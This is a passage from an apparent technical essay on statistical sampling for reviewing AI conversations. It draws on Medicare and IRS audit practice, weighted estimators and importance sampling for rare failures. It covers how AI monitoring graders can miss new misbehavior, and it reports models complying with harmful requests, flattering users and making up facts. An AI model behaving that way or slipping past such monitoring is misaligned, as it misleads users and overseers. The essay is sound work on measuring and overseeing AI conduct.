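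The standard errors in the table somewhat understate the uncertainty in the divided samples. With 1,694 unflagged reviews, there is a 43 percent chance of finding no bad conversations. The estimate would then be about 0.2 percent, and the usual formula would give a standard error of only 0.023 percentage points because it would treat the rate among unflagged conversations as exactly zero. Reviewers should instead apply the rule of three to the unflagged conversations. This gives an upper limit of 0.18 percent for that group and near 0.38 percent for the whole population. If the even split finds no bad conversations in its 1,000 unflagged reviews, the upper limit for the whole population is about 0.5 percent.

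This matters for the developer who will withdraw the update if the misbehavior rate reaches 0.5 percent. Judged by standard error alone, the Neyman split of 2,000 reviews is as precise as about 7,300 simple random reviews. But with confidence limits that account for such small counts, the split lets the developer rule out a rate of 0.5 percent roughly 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the 4,200 simple random reviews. That is still a good result for fewer than half as many reviews.

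If the budget is 5,000 reviews, the developer can use 2,000 for measurement in this way and the other 3,000 on flagged conversations. Those 3,000 should find about 600 more bad conversations. With a budget of only 2,000, the choice between the even split and the Neyman split depends on whether the developer needs the extra 140 or so examples more than the tighter limit. Reviewers can also draw both parts as one weighted sample, in which more suspicious conversations are more likely to be selected.

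### Better and worse graders

The best split depends on how many bad conversations the grader misses. Suppose the total stays at 2,495 and every grader flags 10,000 conversations, but a better grader catches 2,396 of the bad ones and a worse grader catches only 500. The Neyman split of 2,000 reviews then changes as follows:

| Bad conversations the grader catches | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Bad conversations found | Standard error |
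|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94 | 1,906 | about 9 | 0.10 points |
| 2,000 | 306 | 1,694 | about 62 | 0.058 points |
| 2,396 | 603 | 1,397 | about 145 | 0.032 points |

Dividing the sample is hardly better than drawing everything at random if the developer uses the worst of these graders. With the best one, reviewers can check twice as many flagged items as before and still get a much smaller standard error. The developer would need more than three times as many reviews to get the same improvement with the original grader.

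Reviewers can't confirm from this sample how good the best grader is. They would usually find nothing bad in 1,397 unflagged conversations, but by the rule of three, the rate of bad ones could still be as high as 0.21 percent, about twenty times the true rate.

### Medicare keeps the two jobs apart

Medicare, the US health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, assigns random and targeted reviews to different contractors. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the program, has one contractor review a random sample of claims to estimate the improper payment rate. Other contractors, called recovery auditors, look for wrongly paid claims so the agency can recover the money.

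CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) forbids Medicare recovery auditors to mix random and targeted checks. It cites a 2003 law under which contractors may select claims at random only to establish an error rate. Recovery auditors must instead use data analysis to choose the claims most likely to contain improper payments, and they may not pick a claim just because it is expensive. Random reviews still guide their choices, because CMS tells them to cover the kinds of claims and providers that show frequent errors in the random sample.

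Medicare does far more targeted reviews than random ones. According to GAO's *Medicare Program Integrity* (2013), recovery auditors examined the medical records behind 1,121,509 claims in 2012, while the error-rate contractor did so for a random sample of 41,396, a ratio of 27 to 1. The recovery auditors' reviews had increased by 77 percent in a year, while the random sample had shrunk by 14 percent. Shifting toward targeted reviews is reasonable if the random sample is already large enough to estimate the error rate, since finding more wrongly paid claims doesn't require a more precise rate.

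The sample size CMS needs depends on how finely it wants to divide the result. Until 2002, an inspector general estimated the rate from about 6,000 claims a year. CMS says this was enough for a national figure but not for separate figures by contractor, type of service or type of provider. If ten groups share a sample equally, the standard error for each is about three times the national one. CMS enlarged the sample when it took over, and now reviews about 37,500 claims a year, down from 50,000 for fiscal 2024.

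Error rates can differ widely between categories. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* reports an overall improper payment rate of 6.55 percent, or $28.83 billion, for fiscal 2025. The rate was 24.12 percent for medical equipment and supplies but 3.15 percent for the main category of hospital inpatient claims. An AI developer who wants separate rates for coding and medical conversations, or for each country, must count the reviews in each group, because a large total can include groups with almost no data.

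Medicare also pays the two kinds of reviewer differently. GAO reports that recovery auditors received 9 to 12.5 percent of the payments they corrected, while the error-rate contractor's pay didn't depend on its findings. During a trial of the recovery audit program, health care providers complained that the fees made auditors too quick to call a claim improper. CMS later stopped paying the fee for decisions overturned on appeal. Paying reviewers for each case they find may be acceptable in targeted checks if appeals can correct unjustified findings, but it would be a bad way to pay reviewers whose findings are used to estimate a rate.

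### How the IRS cut its research audits

The IRS has had to make its choices with less and less money. Its random sample is now a small fraction of what it was when the National Research Program began, as GAO's figures show:

| Tax year | Approximate returns in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First sample under the program |
| 2006 | 12,800 | IRS began combining three years into one estimate |
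| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | No large change in size |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Temporary cut to save money during a redesign |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | New process for finding the smallest adequate sample |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 chosen by the old method and 4,000 by a new one |
| 2020 | 1,500 | Only the random part of the new method |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 random and 2,500 targeted |

The 2006 cut did fairly little harm. By pooling three years of audits, the IRS kept its statistical confidence with a smaller sample each year, though a pooled figure takes longer to reflect a change in behavior. Nothing similar offset the 2016 cut from 14,000 returns to 4,000, which, other things being equal, makes the standard error almost twice as large.

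The IRS introduced its new method in 2019 to get more from the audits it could still afford. AI models score each return for its risk of noncompliance and for how much an audit might change the tax. The IRS then sorts the returns into subgroups by how much they might reveal about kinds of noncompliance that are new or have not been seen recently. It draws 1,500 returns at random from these subgroups, and every return has a chance of being chosen. From the remaining returns, it selects 2,500 that are more likely to yield a large change in tax.

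More than 60 percent of the new sample therefore goes where the IRS expects to find money. Neyman allocation would also give high-income returns a much larger share of the audits than their share of all returns, even though it split the invented conversations very differently. The tax gap is a sum of money, and high-income returns can be wrong by very large amounts, so their standard deviation is high. The 2,500 returns help to measure overall noncompliance only if the IRS knows the chance it had of selecting each one. If it doesn't, only the 1,500 can support an unbiased estimate by themselves.

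The IRS seems to have considered the random part of its sample essential. When a backlog from the pandemic forced it to shrink the 2020 sample, it dropped the targeted returns and kept the 1,500 randomly selected ones.

A smaller sample gives less detail. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to lower-paid workers, but the redesigned sample has included fewer than 500. If the sampling is otherwise similar, this more than doubles the standard error of an estimate based on those returns alone. IRS officials told GAO that the new approach may improve information about high-income taxpayers, but that they would know less about some individual lines of the return. They also expected having less data on certain credits to delay their estimates of improper payments.

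GAO criticized how the IRS introduced the AI models, though it did not object to using them. The documents did not record which design options officials had finally chosen, and some contradicted each other, so an analyst could not have used them to rerun the selection. The IRS also dropped the old method after 2019, before it had the audit results needed to compare the two methods and without a plan for evaluating the new one.

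The agency has since fixed much of this. By August 2025, according to GAO, it had documented the design of the models, how to run them and when to update them. It had also written a plan for the comparison, although one part was unfinished. It had put work on a process for validating the models on hold because of other priorities.

The one thing the IRS did well here was to run both the old and new methods on the same year's returns. A developer that changes how it samples conversations should also run both methods over the same period, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the measured rate comes from the model's behavior or from the new sampling method. The developer should finish the comparison before dropping the old method.

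### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

Random audits often fall on people who paid the right amount, which is a long-standing objection to them. Before the National Research Program, the IRS ran random audits in which examiners checked every line of the return. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1993) describes the agency's own worry that these audits cost too much, produced data too late and intruded too much on compliant taxpayers.

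No provision allows the IRS to compensate people it audits at random, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the agency and argues for a change in the law. The law also gives them no relief from any tax, interest or penalties that result from the audit. Compensation seems fair, since their audits serve the public and the IRS had no particular reason to suspect them.

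The IRS's experience without random audits is the best answer to the objection that they burden compliant taxpayers. After its study of returns for 1988, the IRS did no more random audits until the National Research Program's study of returns for 2001. In a 2003 report, GAO found that the formulas for choosing operational audits had become outdated and that a large and growing number of those audits were falling on compliant taxpayers. Stopping random audits had therefore also burdened innocent people, and there are many more operational audits than research audits.

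The IRS can also reduce the work in each research audit. GAO's *New Compliance Research Effort* (2002) describes how the agency planned to check sampled returns against other information first, then limit most audits to the lines it could not verify that way. It would also audit 1,683 of the returns line by line to find out what this shortcut missed, so that it could correct the resulting bias.

Random selection can be embarrassing as well as burdensome. In *Improving the IRS National Research Program*, Steuerle recalls that the program drew attention when it audited two former FBI leaders whom President Trump had often attacked. He thought the matter would most likely turn out to be nothing. An agency can answer suspicions of targeting much more easily if it has kept a record of how it made the draw, and the same is true of an AI developer whose reviewers happen to read a journalist's conversations.

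With AI, the burden of a review is mainly a loss of privacy. Users don't have to search for receipts as audited taxpayers do, but a stranger may read what they wrote about their health or their marriage. Users also differ from taxpayers in that reviewers are inspecting the model's conduct, and the user is usually a bystander even when the model misbehaves.

Targeted review exposes only somewhat fewer conversations in which the model did nothing wrong. In the invented population, 2,000 simple random reviews expose about 1,995 such conversations, the Neyman split exposes about 1,938, and reading only flagged conversations exposes 1,600. Flagged conversations may also be more sensitive than average if the grader flags topics such as self-harm.

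Calculating the sample size in advance protects users' privacy because it tells reviewers when to stop reading. Sampling the conversations the grader flagged separately from the rest also helps, since reviewers can then reach the same precision with fewer conversations. A sample too small to settle the decision it was meant for is hard to justify, because the developer has invaded some people's privacy for nothing.

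Developers can also copy the lighter audits. Reviewers can remove names and other identifying details before they read, and an automated grader can go through the random sample first and leave only the unclear cases to people. As with the 1,683 full audits, people would still need to read a random selection of the conversations the grader didn't pass on, to learn what it missed.

Letting users opt out gives them the most control, but it changes what the developer can measure. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT traffic, for instance, left out everyone who had opted out. If those people use the model differently, sampling more conversations from the remaining users won't correct the resulting bias.

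## Drawing one sample that both finds cases and gives an unbiased rate

Splitting the budget between flagged and unflagged conversations treats all the flagged ones alike. But most graders produce a score, and a conversation that was barely flagged may be much less suspicious than the one ranked highest. Reviewers can use the whole range of scores by giving every conversation a selection probability that rises with how suspicious it is, then drawing a single sample. The sample will contain many bad conversations, and it will still give an unbiased misbehavior rate if the analyst corrects for the unequal probabilities.

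### Counting each case by its chance of selection

The standard correction is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, which weights each inspected case by the inverse of its selection probability. A bad conversation that had a 0.5 chance of selection counts as 2, and one that had a 0.01 chance counts as 100. To get the rate, the analyst adds up the weights of the bad conversations in the sample and divides by the total number of conversations in the population.

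Suppose the traffic contains exactly two bad conversations, A with a selection probability of 0.5 and B with 0.01, and whether one is selected doesn't affect the other. There are four possible results:

| Bad conversations in the sample | Chance | Estimated number of bad conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 49.5% | 0 |
| A only | 49.5% | 2 |
| B only | 0.5% | 100 |
| Both | 0.5% | 102 |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their chances, is 2, which is correct. This works for any set of cases because a bad case with selection probability *p* enters the sample with chance *p* and counts as 1/*p* when it does, so on average it contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1. Poor scores from the grader make the estimate noisier but never bias it.

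The estimate can be very noisy. In this example it is 0 or 2 in 99 percent of samples and 100 or 102 in the rest, so the standard error is 10, five times the true number. Each bad case adds (1 − *p*)/*p* to the variance (the square of the standard error), which is 1 for A and 99 for B. Nearly all the noise therefore comes from B, the bad conversation that the grader rated safe.

One remedy is to cap the weights, as *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity* (2026) does in a method for choosing where to test for disease. If no case may count as more than 20, the standard error in the example falls from 10 to 2.2, but the average estimate also falls, from 2 to 1.2. Setting a minimum selection probability before the draw avoids this bias. With a minimum of 0.05, B counts as 20 because its chance of selection is actually one in twenty, and the standard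 error is 4.5. However, reviewers must then read more conversations that look safe.

Weighting can't correct for a selection probability of zero. If the program never selected conversations with scores as low as B's, the estimate would average 1 instead of 2, however large the sample. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) likewise points out that weighting can't recover a group that never complains. The analyst must either leave that group out of the claim or inspect some of its cases directly.

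Leaving out the weights is just as bad. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) considers a program that audits every case with a score above 0.5 and a small share of the others. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each outcome equals its score, the true average is 0.5, but the plain average of the audited cases is close to 0.75. An analyst who compares two options by their plain averages can pick the worse one, and further audits make the wrong answer look more certain.

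Finer scores can make the estimate more precise. In the invented population of a million conversations, the best two-group split of 2,000 reviews gave a standard error of 0.058 percentage points. Suppose the grader scores 90,000 of the unflagged conversations as slightly suspicious, and these include 400 of the 495 bad ones it didn't flag. Giving those 90,000 a higher selection probability than the other unflagged conversations cuts the standard error to 0.043 points with the same number of reviews. About 960 reviews would still go to the 900,000 least suspicious conversations, where reviewers would usually find none of the 95 bad ones. If they did find one, it would count as about 940 bad conversations and raise the estimated rate by more than a third.

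*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest. It measures the share of each day's views that go to content violating a given policy. Each day the system draws a random sample that favors content with many views or a high risk score, and a language model labels the sample.

### The IRS experiment

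Henderson and colleagues tested several ways to choose a batch of tax returns each year that yields as much unpaid tax as possible, while using the same audits to estimate the average correction across all returns, audited or not. They call this the "optimize-and-estimate" problem. It is a variant of the bandit problem, in which a gambler learns which slot machines pay best by playing them. Here each return can be audited only once, so the tax agency has to learn from features that returns share.

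For each year from 2006 to 2014, Henderson and colleagues used each method to select 600 returns from a random 80 percent of the returns in the research audits, about 11,000 on average. Results arrived a year late, so the selections for 2008 could use only the results from 2006, and the selections for the first two years were random. They repeated this 20 times with different random subsets, using the same 20 for every method. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted each return's correction from 500 items of information.

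They compared three simple selection rules with random selection:

- Greedy selection takes the 600 returns with the highest predicted corrections.
- Epsilon-greedy selection makes each pick at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the highest remaining prediction. With epsilon at 0.1, about 60 of the 600 picks are random.
- Optimism-based selection adds a bonus to a return's prediction when the trees disagree about it, so that the IRS audits more of the returns it knows little about.

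For all three rules, the researchers estimated the overall average from the random forest's predictions for every return. These estimates tend to be biased because the model's predictions determine which data it is trained on. Audits correct the model where it overrates a kind of return, but nobody audits the kinds it underrates, so it keeps underrating them, as does a DIF formula trained on operational audits. A grader retrained only on the conversations it flagged would have the same problem.

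The optimism-based rule is meant to help with this, but it mostly led to more audits of high-income taxpayers without recovering more money than greedy selection. Corrections to high-income returns vary a lot, so the trees' predictions for them may still differ even after many audits. The rule might similarly select long agent tasks for review if their outcomes are hard to predict.

### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

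Henderson and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), favors risky returns while keeping every selection probability known. It has seven steps:

1. **Score.** The random forest predicts the correction for each return.
2. **Take the top.** The program selects a fixed number of returns with the highest predictions. In both of the settings reported below, this is 80 percent of the budget, or 480 returns.
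3. **Transform.** A function stretches or compresses the gaps between the remaining predictions without changing their order. One version is exp(*αr*), where *r* is the prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. A large *α* strongly favors risky returns, and an *α* near zero treats all returns almost equally.
4. **Bin.** The program groups returns with similar transformed scores. Each bin must hold at least as many returns as there are picks left, which is 120 here.
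5. **Set the bin probabilities.** Each bin's probability is proportional to its average transformed score, subject to a floor that keeps low-risk bins in play.
6. **Draw.** For each of the 120 picks, the program draws a bin using these probabilities, then draws a return from that bin, with equal chances for all the returns not yet picked.
7. **Weight.** With *m* draws, a return in a bin of *N* returns with bin probability *π* has a selection probability of *mπ*/*N*. Its correction is multiplied by the inverse of that. The 480 top returns were certain to be picked, so they count once.

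An invented example with three bins shows what the weights look like:

| Group | Returns | Bin probability | Expected picks | Each pick counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions | 480 | none | 480 | 1 |
| High-risk bin | 288 | 0.6 | 72 | 4 |
| Middle bin | 720 | 0.3 | 36 | 20 |
| Low-risk bin | 9,000 | 0.1 | 12 | 750 |

About 12 audits represent the 9,000 returns in the low-risk bin, so one large correction there can change the whole estimate.

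The minimum bin size ensures that a bin can't run out of returns, even if all 120 draws land on it. The program also keeps the bin probabilities fixed during the draw, because recalculating them after every pick would make the true selection probabilities very hard to work out.

An analyst needs to know each case's selection probability to weight it correctly, so selecting at random isn't enough by itself. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit method, draws a random value for each case from the model's range of plausible predictions and picks the cases with the highest values. Henderson and colleagues tried to estimate its selection probabilities on a Census income survey by rerunning each selection 1,000 times, and about 75 percent of the estimates were zero. Some of those cases may have had a small chance of selection, because a case with a one-in-10,000 chance has about a 90 percent chance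 of never appearing in 1,000 runs.

The score used in the first step affects which cases reviewers find. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared models that predict whether a taxpayer underreported by more than $200 with models that predict the amount. Predicting the amount brought in more revenue and shifted audits toward high-income taxpayers. Similarly, a developer who most wants to find dangerous misbehavior should score conversations by expected severity instead of by the chance that anything is wrong. The weighted estimate is unbiased with either score.

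### What the experiment found

In the results below, bias is the average percentage difference between the estimate and the truth, ignoring its sign. Spread is the standard deviation of that difference across the 20 runs. Overall error is the root mean squared error, which combines the two. "Epsilon-only" uses the same picks as epsilon-greedy but bases its estimate on only the 60 or so random picks.

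| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Optimism-based | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| ABS, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Epsilon-only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| ABS, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% |
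| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% |

ABS recovered more than three times as much money as random selection, with almost no measured bias. Epsilon-only is also unbiased in theory, and its measured bias of 4.3 percent could easily be due to chance because it uses so few random picks.

The figures for random selection are slightly inconsistent, because the overall error is smaller than the spread, which shouldn't happen if both cover the same results. The mismatch is too small to affect the main comparisons. The researchers also capped the largest 1 percent of corrections, which probably makes the estimates look steadier than they would with the actual amounts.

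Henderson and colleagues write that ABS can keep the variance to 1.7 times that of a random sample, but 1.7 is the ratio of the standard deviations in their table, 24.5 to 14.7. The variance is about 2.8 times as large, so 600 ABS picks are only about as informative as 216 random ones. They make the same mistake when comparing ABS with epsilon-only, and there it understates ABS's advantage. They report that the second ABS setting improves the variance by 35 percent, but that is the fall in the standard deviation. The variance falls by 57 percent.

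Part of that advantage comes from the number of random picks, since ABS made 120 and epsilon-only about 60. When the researchers raised epsilon to 0.2, epsilon-only also made about 120 and recovered $38.7 million with a spread of 29.9 percent. The second ABS setting still recovers more money with less spread, while the first recovers more money with slightly more spread. ABS also takes more tuning. The researchers' grid had 480 combinations of settings for ABS and eight for epsilon-greedy, though they chose among them using separate runs.

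Ordinary epsilon-greedy recovered about as much money as ABS, and its overall error was 10.5 percent, compared with 26.8 and 34.2 percent for the two ABS settings. It was the best choice in this experiment for anyone who only wanted the estimate closest to the truth. One likely reason is that the random forest learned from earlier years' audits, while each ABS estimate used only the current year's.

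The Census income data gave a similar result. ABS had a bias of 1.3 percent or less but a spread of about 26 percent. Epsilon-greedy, with epsilon at 0.4, had a bias of about 7 percent and a spread of about 11 percent. However, it found over a quarter less income than ABS.

### When a guarantee matters more than a closer estimate

The reason to use ABS is therefore that it guarantees an unbiased estimate. Henderson and colleagues could calculate epsilon-greedy's bias because they had the audit result for every return. An agency using the method in practice would have results only for the returns it audited. It could check the model's estimate against one from its 60 random picks, but that second estimate has a spread of 37 percent, which is too wide to detect a bias of 6 percent.

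The bias could also change without anyone noticing. Suppose a new version of an AI model starts misbehaving in a way that is new to the grader. The rate predicted from the grader's scores might stay flat while the true rate doubles. A Horvitz-Thompson estimate would rise on average, because every conversation had some chance of being selected.

Bias also makes confidence intervals misleading. An analyst who calculated a 95 percent interval from the greedy method's spread alone would get about plus or minus 17 percent. With a constant bias of 16.4 percent and normally distributed errors, that interval would contain the true value only about 54 percent of the time. The same kind of interval for epsilon-greedy would contain it about 87 percent of the time.

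Accumulating data reduces chance errors but may not reduce a bias. If epsilon-greedy's bias stayed at 6.1 percent and the errors in different years were independent, the average of the second ABS setting's estimates would become more accurate than epsilon-greedy's after about 15 years, which is far too long for a tax agency to wait. An AI developer might get an equivalent amount of data quickly, since reading a conversation takes much less time than auditing a tax return. But more data could also reduce the model's bias, so the second ABS setting might take longer to become more accurate.

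A developer with a few hundred reviews who wants a rough internal forecast can reasonably use the grader's predictions plus some random picks. For a published rate, or a decision about whether a model has crossed a limit, the unbiased estimate is better despite its extra noise, and the developer should plan enough reviews to reduce it. Calculating both takes little extra work. If the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the predictions are probably wrong.

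### Entropy regularization and later methods

*Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) replaces the bins with a separate probability for each case. The method chooses the probabilities that maximize the expected reward plus *β* times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. The user sets *β*. For a single pick, each case's probability is then proportional to exp(score/*β*). If two conversations have scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about 7 times as likely to be picked when *β* is 0.4, and about 55 times as likely when *β* is 0.2.

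To select many cases, the program multiplies these probabilities by the number of picks. If a case's result exceeds 1, the program always selects that case and recalculates the probabilities for the rest. On four public datasets covering incomes, voter turnout and insurance claims, this method usually gave less variance than ABS for the same reward.

Drawing a sample of exactly the right size with these probabilities is difficult, so Chugg and colleagues used a fast approximation called Pareto sampling. Its true selection probabilities differ slightly from the intended ones, but the resulting bias was small in their tests. An AI developer could use a simpler method: generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each conversation, and review the conversation if the number is below that conversation's selection probability. The probabilities are then exact, but the sample size varies, so a plan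 for 2,000 reviews would usually produce between about 1,910 and 2,090.

Chugg and colleagues also tested a doubly robust estimate, which combines predictions with weighting. It starts with the grader's prediction for every case. For each reviewed case, it then subtracts the prediction from the actual result, divides the difference by the selection probability, and adds the result as a correction. If the probabilities are exact and the predictions don't depend on the current sample's results, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

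In the earlier example, suppose the grader predicts 0.8 for A. A then always contributes 0.8, plus (1 − 0.8)/0.5 = 0.4 if reviewers read it. Its average contribution is still 1, but its share of the standard error falls from 1 to 0.2. But if the grader predicts only 0.01 for B, B adds 99 when reviewers read it, and the estimate is almost as noisy as before. The method removes noise from bad conversations that the grader recognizes, but when misbehavior is rare, most of the noise comes from the bad conversations it misses.

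Later research has focused more on estimating the rate than on finding cases. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) direct reviewers to the cases where a model is least certain and rely on the model's predictions elsewhere, while still producing valid confidence intervals. This suits measurement better than enforcement, because a reviewer looking for misbehavior would want to see a conversation that the grader is 99 percent sure is bad, but reading it adds little to the estimate.

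The method also depends on how well the model's uncertainty scores predict its errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) proposes a more cautious way to sample, because poor scores can make the estimates too noisy. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, use data to learn which selection probabilities give the lowest variance instead of assuming the uncertainty scores are accurate.

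*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) tested what happens when past errors are a bad guide. In one artificial dataset of 4,000 records, the true results changed while everything visible in the records stayed the same. With about 100 audits, sampling guided by past errors had a typical error 15 percent larger than uniform sampling. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.9 percent for uniform sampling. The case was deliberately difficult, but new kinds of AI misbehavior could produce a similar one. Setting a fairly high minimum selection probability limits the damage.

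### What an AI program must record

None of these estimates is possible unless the program saves the selection probabilities when it draws the sample. For each draw, it should keep:

- the list of conversations that were eligible
- the grader's version and the score it gave each conversation
- the settings that turned scores into probabilities, including any minimum
- each conversation's selection probability
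- the random seed or random numbers behind the draw
- the outcome for every selected conversation, including any that reviewers didn't finish

With these records, another analyst can rerun the selection. The IRS's documentation of its AI models was incomplete when GAO reviewed it. Complete records also let an analyst check that the weights of all the selected conversations, good and bad, add up to roughly the number of eligible ones. In the three-bin example, the expected total is 480 + 288 + 720 + 9,000, or 10,488. A total far from that would suggest a mistake in the draw or the log.

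Analysts need to know each record's selection probability, not just the average. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* gives an example with two equally common types of record. One type has a value of 0 and a selection probability of 0.1, and the other has a value of 2 and a selection probability of 0.9. An analyst who knows only that half of all records were selected will weight the selected records equally and get an average of 1.8, when the true average is 1. Checking the one-half figure wouldn't reveal the problem, because that figure is accurate.

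Recalculating the probabilities later is also a mistake. Suppose reviewers find B, which had a 0.01 chance of selection, and the developer then retrains the grader on what they found. The new grader would probably give B a high score. If an analyst uses that score to calculate a selection probability of 0.5, B will count as 2 conversations instead of 100. The error would be systematic because retraining raises the scores of the bad conversations that the old grader missed. The developer can update the grader between draws, as long as each sample keeps the probabilities used to draw it.

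What people do after the draw can also make the recorded probability wrong. Chugg and colleagues show that a case contributes to the estimate, on average, its true value multiplied by its real selection probability and divided by the recorded one. If reviewers skip a fifth of the low-scoring conversations because they look dull, the bad conversations in that group will count for only four-fifths as much as they should. Drawing a new sample because the first one looked odd also changes the real probabilities.

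When staff add conversations by hand, perhaps after a complaint, nobody knows what chance each one had of being added. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) lists how to estimate such probabilities, when experts choose cases or data arrives opportunistically, as an open question. Reviewers should still read these conversations, but the analyst should count one toward the rate only if the random draw also selected it, using its probability of selection in that draw.

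## Estimating failures too rare for a random sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Reviewers would have to read about 250 million conversations to find the 25 cases needed for a relative standard error of 20 percent. Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily reduces that number only if the grader recognizes the failure.

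Failures this rare still happen often in a popular product. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs in one of every 10 million messages would happen about 250 times a day.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Some failures are rare because few users send the input that causes them. Others follow ordinary inputs, but the model responds badly only once in millions of tries because its output is partly random. A prompt that always causes a failure but appears in one conversation in 10 million produces the same misbehavior rate as a one-in-10-million chance of failure in every conversation.

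To study rare outputs, a developer can send the same input to the model repeatedly, without reading more users' conversations. This doesn't help with rare inputs, because the developer first has to find them.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave one response to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6 percent of them. When it gave 10,000 responses to each request, choosing words with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

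These results depend on a very accurate judge. If the AI judge labeled one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, 63 percent of requests would appear to have at least one harmful response among their 10,000, even if the model never complied. Sampling 10,000 responses per request is also expensive, and it is too few to measure a failure that occurs once in a million responses.

### Importance sampling

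Importance sampling gets around this by sampling from a distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the difference. With a language model, it works as follows:

1. Make an altered version of the model that fails much more often.
2. Sample responses from the altered version and have a judge label the failures.
3. For each failure, divide the probability that the original model would give that exact response by the probability that the altered version would. This ratio is the response's weight.
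4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of responses sampled.

The third step is possible because a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The weights work as they do in a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, so a failure that the altered version produces 2,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

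Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of responding harmfully to some request. It can give the harmful information plainly or put it in a story. Two altered versions make harmful responses equally common overall:

| Harmful response | Original model | Balanced version | Weight | Lopsided version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00004 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| In a story | 0.00006 | 0.12 | 0.0005 | 0.000006 | 10 |

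Out of 1,000 responses from the balanced version, about 200 are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, which is correct. The relative standard error is about 6 percent. Getting the same precision by sampling from the original model would take about 2.5 million responses.

### Under-coverage

The lopsided version also produces about 200 harmful responses, but they are nearly always plain ones. In 99.4 percent of samples, no harmful story appears and the estimate is about 0.00004, which is 60 percent too low. In the other 0.6 percent, a single harmful story with a weight of 10 makes the estimate about a hundred times too high. The average over many samples is still correct, but a developer who draws one sample will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

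This problem, called under-coverage, occurs when the altered version produces some kind of failure too rarely compared with the original model. It usually doesn't show in the sample. In the example, the standard error calculated from the observed weights is about 6 percent of the estimate, but the real standard error is nearly eight times the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain where the extra error comes from. If a share *r* of the altered version's responses are failures, the squared relative standard error for *n* responses is

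(1 − *r* + *D*)/(*rn*).

*D* measures how far the altered version's mix of failures differs from the original model's. To calculate it, one squares each kind's share of the original model's failures, divides by its share of the altered version's failures, adds up the results and subtracts 1. *D* is zero for the balanced version and about 12,000 for the lopsided one. Nearly all of the 12,000 comes from the harmful stories, so a sample without any of them gives an estimate of *D* close to zero.

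Checking that the weights average about 1 across all responses, including harmless ones, doesn't help either. Harmful stories make up only 0.006 percent of what the original model writes, so the average hardly changes if they are missing.

A better check is to sample the original model directly, even if the sample is too small to measure the rate well. An estimate of 0.00004 predicts four harmful responses in 100,000. If the developer finds ten, the estimate is probably too low, because a correct estimate would produce ten or more less than 1 percent of the time. When failures are too rare for this check, the developer can build several altered versions in different ways and compare their estimates. If the estimates differ widely, at least one leaves something out, but they could also agree because they all leave out the same thing.

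### How well altered models work

Angell and colleagues made their altered models more willing to comply with harmful requests, but kept them close enough to the originals to prevent extreme weights. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 responses by the altered models agreed with estimates from 10,000 responses by the originals. The researchers report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the originals directly. It also helped measure how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, especially where this was rare.

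Their check is weak for the rarest failures. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the direct sample contains one case on average, so its relative standard error is about 100 percent. The researchers also excluded any request for which direct sampling found no cases. One of their published estimates is about five in a trillion, which no direct sample could confirm.

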